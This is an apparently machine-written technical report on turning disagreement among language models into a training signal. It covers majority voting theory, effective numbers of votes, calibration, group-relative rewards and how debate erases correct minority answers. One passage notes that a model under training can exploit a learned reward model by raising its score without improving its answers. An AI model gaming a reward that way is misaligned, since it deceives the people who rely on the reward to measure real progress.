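# Using disagreement between models as a training signal: learning which disagreements precede correct answers

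## The idea and the terms it needs

Different language models often give different answers to the same question, and so do repeated runs of a single model. Using disagreement as a training signal means recording these differences, finding which ones tended to accompany correct answers, and training a model or a small classifier on the result. The method draws on the theory of majority voting, ways of estimating how much to trust an answer, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards for its outputs.

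In an invented example, a shop raises the price of a coat by 20 percent and then cuts the new price by 20 percent. The coat now costs 96 euros, and the question is what it cost originally. Models A and B answer 96 euros, reasoning that the two changes cancel. Model C multiplies 1.2 by 0.8 to get 0.96, then divides 96 by 0.96 to get 100 euros. C is correct, but a majority vote would select 96.

Ordinary training needs an answer key, a set of reference answers that a program or person uses to mark outputs right or wrong. In the key, the answer to this question is 100, so A and B each get a zero and C gets a one. Training then makes each model less likely to repeat a wrong answer and more likely to repeat a right one. A's mark doesn't depend on C's answer.

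The other kind of training keeps the whole episode as one example: a two-to-one vote, a dissenter that did a calculation, a majority that used a shortcut instead, and the fact, taken from the answer key, that the dissenter was right. One example proves little, but suppose a few thousand such records include 400 in which the dissenter calculated and the majority used a shortcut, and the dissenter was right in 240 of them. On the next question with that pattern, the dissenter's answer has roughly a 60 percent chance of being right, although two of the three models oppose it. Making this estimate requires an answer key for the earlier questions but not for the new one.

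### Splits, correct minorities and informative disagreements

A panel is a set of models, or repeated runs of one model, that answer the same question. A split is a question on which panel members disagree. The majority answer is the one that the most members give, even if they make up less than half of the panel. An answer's vote share is the fraction of the panel that gives it. If two of three members answer 96 euros and one answers 100 euros, the vote shares are two thirds and one third.

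A correct minority is a split in which the majority answer is wrong and an outvoted answer is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for panels of three and calls it "Minority Truth"; *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses "minority-correct" for the same situation. When the majority is wrong, the minority can be wrong too. If C had made a division error and answered 98, all three models would have been wrong, and replacing the majority's answer with C's would have gained nothing. A split with a wrong majority is certain to contain a correct minority only when the question has two possible answers.

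A disagreement is informative when its observable features change the probability that a given answer is right. Features are facts about the split that one can measure without knowing the right answer, such as the vote margin, who changed position, or where the lines of reasoning parted. In symbols, a feature $f$ is informative about an answer $a$ if

$$P(a \text{ is right} \mid f) \neq P(a \text{ is right}).$$

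Suppose dissenters in the invented collection are right in 30 percent of all two-to-one splits. The pattern of calculation against shortcut is informative because it raises that figure to 60 percent. A pattern in which the dissenter ignores a fact in the question might lower it to 5 percent, which would also be informative, but in the majority's favour. A correct minority is uninformative if nothing observable distinguishes its split from those in which the dissenter was wrong.

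Vote counts alone discard most of this information. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) describes two questions that both end in a three-to-two vote. On one, the minority cites different evidence and argues weakly; on the other, it brings in information that the majority overlooked. Counting votes assigns 60 percent confidence to both majorities. Reasoning also matters when models agree, and *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) separates agreement in conclusion from agreement in reasoning. Two models may reach the same answer through different reasoning, or reason alike and reach different answers. In the coat example, A and B share both their answer and their reasoning, so B's vote is rather weak support for A's, since the same mistaken shortcut explains both.

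### Three sources of disagreement

Repeated runs of one model differ because the model draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. The spread of its answers shows how strongly it favours one of them. Self-consistency, a method that takes the most frequent answer over many runs, relies on this. But a model can make the same mistake every time. If model A wrongly answers 96 in all ten runs, comparing those runs won't reveal the error.

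Comparing different models can expose such a mistake, even when each model always gives the same answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the two kinds of variation separately. It uses variation among one model's own answers to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, the unpredictability of that model's response. It uses the additional distance between those answers and other models' answers to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which here means doubt about whether this was the right model to ask. Neither quantity identifies which model is wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), in which a second model scores the first model's answer, states that the second model's probabilities must track correctness better than the first model's do.

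Disagreement can also appear or disappear after models read each other's answers. He and colleagues have three models answer alone and then debate for two rounds. In each round, every model sees the others' latest responses, updates its answer, and states whether it changed position and why. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes how the majority pressures members to conform, but members who are right can convince the rest even when outnumbered. B might read C's multiplication and switch to 100 euros. Or C might give in, and the final votes would then be unanimous for a wrong price. The dissent would be lost unless someone had kept the answers from before the debate.

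### The Condorcet jury theorem

Trust in majorities has a mathematical basis, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Assume a question with two possible answers and an odd number $n$ of voters, each of whom is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

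If $p$ is above one half (and below 1), $P_n$ rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, additional voters make the majority worse. For three voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the possible outcomes are:

| Votes | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.7³ | 0.343 |
| Two right, one wrong | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 0.441 |
| One right, two wrong | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² | 0.189 |
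| All three wrong | 0.3³ | 0.027 |

The majority is right in the top two cases, so its probability of being right is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, which is 8.4 percentage points higher than a single voter's. With five such voters, it would be 0.837.

Despite this gain, a split majority is no more reliable than a single voter. This panel splits on 63 percent of questions, and on those the majority is right with probability 0.441 / 0.63 = 0.7, because two opposing votes cancel and the third decides. In the other 30 percent of splits, the minority is correct. A rule that recognised every one of these cases would raise the panel's accuracy from 0.784 to 0.973. Under Condorcet's assumptions, knowing which voter dissented could not help such a rule, since all voters are equally reliable and err independently. The rule would need voters who differ in reliability, or whose mistakes can be recognised in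 some other way.

Language models violate the assumption of independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that two models often agree even when both are wrong. In the extreme case, all three voters always err together, and the majority is right 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single voter. The panel's effective number of votes, the number of independent voters who would carry the same information, is then one.

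### Two ways to check a score

A method that turns disagreement into a probability has to pass two checks. The first uses AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. Of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so on unanimous questions, where every majority answer has a vote share of 1, vote share has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

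Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a method assigns 80 percent to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right; if only 60 are, the gap is 20 points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated probability (Jiang uses ten) and averages the gaps across bins, with more weight for fuller bins. A score can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but makes well-calibrated scores too low. A method that gives every answer the overall rate of right answers is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

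### Verifiable rewards and group-relative scoring

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number, the reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a term that goes back to *Tulu 3* (2024), a program checks each output and the result sets the reward, typically a fixed positive amount for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for mathematics. The model has to present its final answer in a set format, for example inside a box, so that simple rules can compare it with the known answer. The accuracy reward depends only on that comparison, not on the reasoning before the answer.

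Training also needs a baseline, because a reward of 1 means more on a question that the model usually gets wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap one as part of an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization. Older practice trained a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. Group-relative scoring instead has the model answer the same question $G$ times and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the mean and the standard deviation of its group:

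$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If three runs of one model had produced the answers in the coat example, the rewards would be 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The right answer would score +1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. In general, when a fraction $q$ of the group is right, each right answer scores $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. A single right answer among eight scores +2.65, so the rarer right answers are in a group, the more strongly training reinforces each one.

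When all answers in a group earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes almost nothing to training, even if every answer in it was wrong. This common form of training therefore already learns almost entirely from groups whose answers earn different rewards. It does not use information about why the answers differed or how often similar dissenting answers were correct in the past.

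### Three uses of the signal

Once we have estimated how features of a split relate to correctness, the simplest use of that estimate is to give the panel's majority answer a confidence score, as Jiang's method does. The score is the probability that the answer is right, and the answer itself doesn't change. A system can then withhold answers whose score is too low, or pass them to a person.

The same estimate can be used to choose between answers. He and colleagues train a classifier, which this report calls a gate, to decide whether to keep the majority answer or replace it with the minority's. The gate replaces the answer when the estimated probability that the minority is correct exceeds a threshold. The threshold matters a great deal because a bad replacement loses one correct answer and a good one gains one. Flip precision is the share of replacements that turned a wrong result into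 a right one, counting only those that changed whether the result was right. With seven good replacements and three bad ones, flip precision is 70 percent and the panel gets four more questions right than it would have by keeping the majority answers.

Disagreement can also be used as a reward, but designs differ in what they reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards a question-posing model partly for how much several solver models disagree, regardless of which solver is correct. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) proposes training through "self-disagreement" and targets how a model responds when its answer is challenged, since it may give up a correct answer.

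Rewarding the answers themselves is riskier when there is no answer key. Suppose the three answers to the coat question come from one model, and each gets a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise. Group-relative scoring then gives +0.71 to each wrong answer and −1.41 to the right one, so training strengthens the mistake. Rewarding each answer with its estimated probability of being right, 0.6 for the dissenter's and 0.4 for the majority's, gives the same scores as the key would. Estimates of 0.51 and 0.49 would also give those scores, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any difference to the same size. A slightly wrong estimate can therefore mislead training as much as a wrong answer key. The estimate also comes from a learned model, and Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of their training on reasoning tasks because a model under training can find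 shortcuts that raise such a reward without improving its answers.

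## Choosing the models and recording their answers

Every use of disagreement starts from a record of which model gave which answer. The choice of models determines how often they disagree and how often an outvoted model is right. When the answers are recorded also matters, because models disagree far less after seeing each other's answers, or even after just seeing the question a second time.

### The effective number of votes

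Mark each model's answer to a question with 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that over many questions the marks of each of $k$ models have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the marks of any two models have the correlation $\rho$. At $\rho = 0$, one model's errors carry no information about another's; at $\rho = 1$, the two always fail together. The share of wrong votes on a question is the mean of the $k$ marks, and its variance is

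$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For $n$ independent models the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the mean correlation over all pairs. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples whose members resemble one another. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/\bar\rho$. With a mean correlation of 0.4, no panel of any size is worth more than 2.5 votes.

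Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven companies, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For every pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their most common answer served as the key. The models were wrong on 32 percent of the pairs on average, with a mean error correlation of 0.391:

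$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18.$$

Two models with this error rate would both be wrong on about 11 percent of the questions if their errors were independent, and on about 19 percent at a correlation of 0.391. When one model is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong is 59 percent at this correlation, compared with 32 percent under independence.

The panel's majority answered 72.0 percent of the questions correctly, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, answered 71.8 percent correctly. Kohli estimates that nine independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 84.2 to 77.7 percent and by 91.2 to 88.7 percent. These comparisons slightly favor the best model, because identifying it requires an answer key. On the first dataset, the panel scored about 4.5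 points higher than its average member.

The damage is easiest to see when the results are sorted by vote. Kohli lists them by the entropy of the vote. The table below converts the entropies back into vote counts for questions where at most two answers received votes.

| Vote | Questions | Majority right | Expected from independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | nearly 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
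| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Even a unanimous panel was wrong on one question in eleven, and a five-to-four majority was wrong more often than right.

The same data are more encouraging for training on disagreement, because at least one model was usually right even though correlated errors weakened the majority vote. The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 questions, but all nine models were wrong on only 51. That leaves about 229 questions (a few of them ties) on which at least one outvoted model matched the key. A rule that recognised every such case would have raised accuracy from 72.0 to 94.9 percent.

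Using the votes alone, Kohli could close only a small part of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy added 0.2 points on the first dataset, while a standard statistical method that infers each model's reliability without an answer key lost 1.3. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap. A method that also took account of the correlations closed 21 percent on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. None of these methods used the models' reasoning, and in the main runs the models gave only one-word answers.

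### Shared errors or shared readings

An obvious objection to the figure of 2.18 is that the answer key records only the majority human answer, and Kohli deliberately drew a third of the questions from those on which people disagreed most. If 45 people read a sentence one way and 40 read it another way, nine models that share the second reading all count as wrong, even though almost as many people agree with them. The 51 questions that every model missed are consistent with this objection. Of these, 36 belong to the third with the most human disagreement, and on average 35 percent of the annotators had given the panel's answer. On 22 of them, no answer had the support of half the annotators.

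Still, ambiguity accounts for only part of the correlation. On the 179 questions where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the effective number of votes rises to 2.67, equivalent to a mean correlation of about 0.30. This estimate is rough because Kohli's figures become stable only at 200 to 300 questions. Kohli found further evidence by randomly shuffling each model's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks every other link between the models. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06.

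RewardBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two replies, has a fixed answer key that doesn't depend on a poll of annotators. The correlation on this test was 0.44, which made the nine models worth 1.99 independent votes. All nine also leaned towards the reply labelled A, and this shared bias may have raised the correlation. On balance, the objection raises the estimate for clear questions from about 2.2 independent votes to perhaps 2.7. The objection matters more for what a predictor would learn from such data, because on ambiguous questions the "correct minority" may be the model that reads sentences as most annotators do.

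### Which models to combine

The correlation of errors measures how often models are wrong together, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models. According to Kohli, they found that on some benchmarks, when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. This matters when models vote, because a right answer with only a few supporters can win if the wrong answers are scattered, but not if most of the models give the same wrong answer.

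Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors in Kohli's data. Two models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two models from different companies. The three pairs with the highest correlations all combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.16. A panel with only the best model from each company was worth 1.93 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

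Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models three different prompts each, making 21 judges, and had them decide whether each of 12,726 product descriptions supports a stated attribute (such as colour), contradicts it, or leaves it open. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between two prompts to the same model and 0.34 between two different models. With an overall mean correlation of 0.36, the 21 judges are worth 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, three prompts to one model are worth 1.5 votes, and one prompt to each of three models is worth 1.8. Three prompts to one model were also less accurate, at 89.9 percent compared with 91.8 percent for three models.

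Here, however, the full panel beat its best member, by 95.2 to 92.1 percent, with hardly more effective votes than Kohli's. Some of that lead may come from how the answer key was made. On 88.9 percent of the products, the panel's majority matched the label intended when the product was generated, and the researchers accepted that label without review, so the majority was automatically scored as correct. An annotator later audited 400 of these products and overturned 12 labels, which led the researchers to estimate that about 2 percent of the released labels are still wrong. The panel's lead would disappear if the best judge had been right on every mislabeled product, which is unlikely.

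The other part of the explanation is more general. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, relate the gain from voting to two quantities: $D$, how often two members disagree, and $E$, how often a member is wrong on average. If the majority is wrong at a rate $E_{\text{maj}}$ and each question has $K$ possible answers, they prove that

$$\frac{D}{E} \;\geq\; \frac{E - E_{\text{maj}}}{E} \;\geq\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\cdot\frac{D}{E} - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

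The middle term is the fraction of the average member's errors that voting removes. Suppose the members disagree on 10 percent of the questions. If they are wrong on 40 percent on average, voting can remove at most a quarter of the errors. If they are wrong on 8 percent, the upper limit no longer restricts the result, and with two possible answers the lower limit guarantees that voting removes at least a quarter of them.

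For two models with equal error rates, exactly one is wrong on a fraction $2E(1-E)(1-\rho)$ of the questions, so $D/E$ is at least $2(1-E)(1-\rho)$. This can be worked out for both panels:

| Panel | Average error | Error correlation | $D/E$, at least | Errors removed by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 32.5% | 0.39 | 0.82 | 14% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 judges | 12.0% | 0.36 | 1.13 | 60% |

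The two results fall in the expected order, although the bounds are too wide at these values to predict either one. The proof also assumes, roughly, that close votes are right at least as often as they are wrong, and Kohli's results for five-to-four votes make that doubtful for at least one panel of language models. Theisen and colleagues tested their theory on ordinary classifiers such as image networks and decision trees.

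None of these quantities is quite what a collector of disagreements needs. A weak model with unusual errors raises both the effective number of votes and the rate of disagreement, even if its dissents are nearly always mistakes. In Kohli's panel, Llama 4 Scout contributed the most to the effective number of votes, and removing it cost 0.1 points of accuracy. The more direct measure is the number of questions on which the majority is wrong and a member is right, together with the number of those that each model supplies. (Jiang also tried a panel of different models, which a later section covers.)

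### What one round of debate does to the record

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct, first in a blind round and then in three rounds of debate. Other models had written the code as solutions to programming problems, and Shu determined whether each piece was correct by running it on the problem's full set of tests. In the blind round, no judge saw another's verdict. In each debate round, every judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and then judged the same code again. The verdicts were anonymous and shown in random order.

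Before the debate, the judges were unanimous on only 25 percent of the 600 candidates. They split four to three on 98 candidates, and the majority was right on 65.3 percent of those, compared with 85.5 percent of the rest.

For 291 candidates, all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round:

| Round | Unanimous | Four-to-three splits | Votes changed since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
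| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

The majority's accuracy rose from 91.8 to 92.4 percent, a gain of two candidates. In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 candidates, and a minority of the judges was right on 16 of those. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 candidates, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. In at least 14 of the 16 cases where a minority had been right, the judges ended up unanimously wrong.

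Outside evidence lost its effect at the same time. Shu replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the judges split four to three. In the blind round, the replacements corrected the verdicts on two candidates and made no correct verdict wrong. After any debate round, they changed nothing. The gate that He and colleagues trained, described in a later section, is also applied after a debate.

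Shu repeated the first debate round from the same blind verdicts, with parts of the debate removed, to test whether good arguments had persuaded the dissenters. The comparison covers the 280 candidates with readable verdicts in every condition.

| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous | Share of the full increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind round) | 43.2% | |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% | 69% |
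| No other verdicts, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% | 80% |
| The other judges' real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% | 92% |
| Real verdicts with reasoning (full debate) | 93.9% | 100% |

Four fifths of the increase in unanimity required no other judges. The judges changed between 10.4 and 11.8 percent of their votes in every condition, and the displayed verdicts mainly influenced the direction of those changes. In the real debate, 96.3 percent of the changes went towards the displayed majority, compared with 89.5 percent when the displayed verdicts were random. The reasoning excerpts raised unanimity by 4.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1), which is an upper estimate of the effect of persuasion because the excerpts also made the prompt longer.

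The result from the no-peers condition is the most awkward one for anyone recording disagreements. Many pipelines ask a model to check its work before it commits to an answer, and that step alone can remove most of the disagreements. Some of these are noise, such as those caused by a judge's careless first verdict, but the step also removes the cases where the minority was right.

The judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. In the first debate round, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7 percent of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1 percent. Three of the seven judges made about three quarters of all the changes, and the ranking of judges by how often they changed was almost the same when the verdicts they were shown were random. A panel of steadier models might therefore keep more of its disagreements, and a later section covers training models not to give in. The collapse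 of disagreement seems robust within Shu's set-up. Two further runs ended the first round at 94.0 and 95.3 percent unanimity. On 141 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, unanimity rose from 73.8 to 97.2 percent, while the number of unanimous wrong answers rose from one to seven.

The flat accuracy Shu found is less likely to generalise. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes before and after debate for ten three-member panels of small models from 2023 and 2024. All ten panels got worse on commonsense questions, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Six improved on school mathematics, and one panel fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent on a general knowledge test.

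In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions on which the models in a panel disagreed and at least one was right. Panels of three, debating without a judge, failed to agree on the right answer in 27 to 52 percent of these cases, depending on the models and the test. Panels of two failed in 55 to 86 percent. These figures include debates that ended without agreement, so they overstate how often the right answer disappeared. Panels of three often settled on the right answer, so debate can be worth running for its answers, even though it ruins the record of which models disagreed.

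### Contested questions go missing

Shu's main comparison includes only 291 of the original 600 candidates, because a candidate dropped out as soon as one judge's response contained no readable verdict. The first debate round alone removed 277. Of these, 31.1 percent had been four-to-three splits in the blind round, compared with 3.7 percent of those that stayed. The debate round removed 86 of the 98 four-to-three splits and 81 of the 107 candidates on which the blind majority was wrong, so most of the examples useful for learning to predict correct minorities were lost.

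Shu avoids the resulting bias by following the same candidates through all rounds. Comparing all 600 candidates before the debate with those that remained afterwards would have exaggerated the collapse by about 13 points. But following the same candidates means that the main result describes fairly easy ones, so we can't tell from this experiment what debate does to the hardest splits.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses, so the problem may have more to do with that model than with panels in general. Shu repeated the analysis without that judge and found the same jump in unanimity. But the second analysis covers 298 candidates, hardly more than the first, so it doesn't recover the contested ones.

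Other projects keep the question and fill in an answer when the model's is unreadable. Kohli assigned random labels to 28 unreadable answers, which is harmless for so few but would create false disagreement if there were many more. Scarinci and colleagues counted unreadable answers as "unknown", which is also a valid answer in their task, so a formatting error looks the same as a judgement that the description doesn't settle the question.

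### Few changed votes, many lost splits

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) reported results that at first seem the opposite of Shu's. Committees of two or three models debated 50 survey questions that have no right answer, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Before each turn, Qian told the speaker to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction about tone. In two-member debates, members switched to another option in only 4.1 to 5.2 percent of turns. Across committees of both sizes, 92.2 to 96.6 percent of members' final choices matched their first. When Qian secretly told a member to oppose its partner, the partner switched in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

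Yet Shu's judges also kept 88 percent of their votes. They cast 2,037 votes on the 291 candidates and changed 11.8 percent of them, or about 240. At the start, 176 candidates were split, and a six-to-one split needs only one change to become unanimous. The number of unanimous candidates rose from 115 to 277, an increase of 162, or one for about every 1.5 changed votes. Even at Qian's rate of around 5 percent, a panel of this size would change about 100 votes, enough to make as many as 100 six-to-one splits unanimous. The two results measure different things, and a high rate of unchanged answers doesn't guarantee that the splits survive.

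Shu's rate per vote is still more than twice Qian's, and several differences could explain that. Qian's figures include members who agreed from the start and had nothing to change. A second look can reveal a mistake in code, but an opinion has no comparable mistake to find. Qian's models could also see their own earlier answers. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9 percent before it had stated an answer and 93.0 percent afterwards. Shu describes showing each judge the six other verdicts but doesn't mention showing the judge its own.

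Qian's experiment also shows that recording how strongly a model claims to agree is a poor substitute for recording its answer. Members labelled 70.7 to 96.3 percent of their replies "strongly agree" under friendly instructions and 9.5 to 19.3 percent under hostile ones, but their answers hardly changed.

### A recording procedure

The following procedure puts these findings together. It is a proposal, and its parts have better support than the whole.

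1. Collect at least 300 questions with clear right answers and a key, and have every candidate model answer them alone. Smaller samples give unstable estimates of the effective number of votes.
2. Compute each model's error rate, the error correlation of every pair, and the number of questions on which the majority is wrong and a member is right. Prefer another model to another prompt for a model already on the panel. Leave out any model that adds neither effective votes nor correct minorities.
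3. Fix the model versions, prompts and sampling settings. Have each model answer every question without seeing the other answers and without a request to check its work.
4. Save each full response, including any reasoning, before a program extracts the answer. If the extraction fails, try again on the saved text with a more tolerant program. Asking the model again amounts to a second look, so store any answer obtained that way separately.
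5. Give answers that remain unreadable a code of their own and keep the question in the data. Compare how often they occur in close votes and in lopsided ones. If they cluster in the close votes, repair the answer format or raise the length limit before collecting more.
6. Run any debate afterwards. For each round, store what every model saw, which answer it gave, and how far it claimed to agree. On a sample of the questions, also ask for a second look without other models' answers, to learn how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

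## Measuring how much the models disagree

The first step after recording the models' answers is to measure how much they differ. Measures vary in the data they require (final answers, full texts or the models' internal probabilities), the compute they use, and the errors they miss.

### Counting answers

The most common approach samples one model repeatedly. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). First, a prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model then produces $N$ solutions by random sampling instead of always taking the likeliest next piece of text. Finally, a program extracts the answer $a_k$ from each solution, ignores the reasoning, and selects the most frequent answer. In the notation of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), slightly simplified,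 the selected answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_k = a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when it generated one solution per problem, and 74.4 percent when it generated 40 and chose the answer by vote. Generating 40 solutions takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one, and according to the guide, returns start to diminish at about 40.

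When one model's samples are put to a vote, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another, just as it can with a panel of different models. If the model's most frequent answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

Vote share records how much support the winning answer has, but it ignores how the other votes fell. Vote entropy uses all of them. If $p_a$ is the share of votes for answer $a$, the entropy in bits is

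$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a.$$

It is 0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even split between two answers, and $\log_2 K$ for an even split among $K$. A related measure is the probability that two votes drawn at random (with replacement) differ, $1 - \sum_a p_a^2$. For ten votes:

| Votes | Vote share | Vote entropy | Chance that two votes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.18 |
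| 5–5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| 5–1–1–1–1–1 | 0.5 | 2.16 bits | 0.70 |

The last two rows have the same vote share, but the last has higher entropy, which can wrongly suggest that it is more uncertain. If a model's mistakes tend to differ from one another, five matching answers are stronger evidence when the other five all differ than when they agree on a single alternative. So entropy isn't always better than vote share. With a panel of three, both measures give the same ranking, because they put the only three possible patterns (3–0, 2–1 and 1–1–1) in the same order.

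These measures require only the models' answers, which must be in a form that a program can match exactly. They cannot detect an error when all the models give the same wrong answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

When models answer in sentences, exact matching overstates their disagreement because it counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Suppose that ten replies to a question about the year of an event consist of three that read "1941", three "in 1941", two "1942" and two "the year 1942". The entropy is 1.97 bits over the exact strings, but only 0.97 bits when replies with the same meaning are grouped into a six-to-four split.

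Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for this problem in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Their method samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c), \qquad p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the model's probability for reply $s$ and $c$ is a group. (If the probabilities aren't available, the fraction of replies in each group can stand in for $p(c)$.) Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can check. Ten replies form 45 pairs, so grouping them takes up to 90 checks on top of the ten generations.

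Applied literally, the two-way test would count "1941" and "December 1941" as a disagreement even when both are correct, because "December 1941" implies "1941" but not the reverse. A more serious problem, which vote entropy shares, is that semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times in ten different wordings.

### Separating individual doubt from disagreement

A panel's answers can vary because the models favour different answers or because each model is unsure. Bayesian statistics has a standard way to separate the two, which Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, set out in detail. Let $p_i$ be the probabilities that model $i$ assigns to the possible answers, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all $m$ models. Then

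$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{average individual uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The last term, an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, measures how far the individual models lie from their common average. In practice one computes the other two terms and subtracts. For two models and two possible answers, A and B:

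| Probability of A, model 1 and model 2 | Total | Individual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

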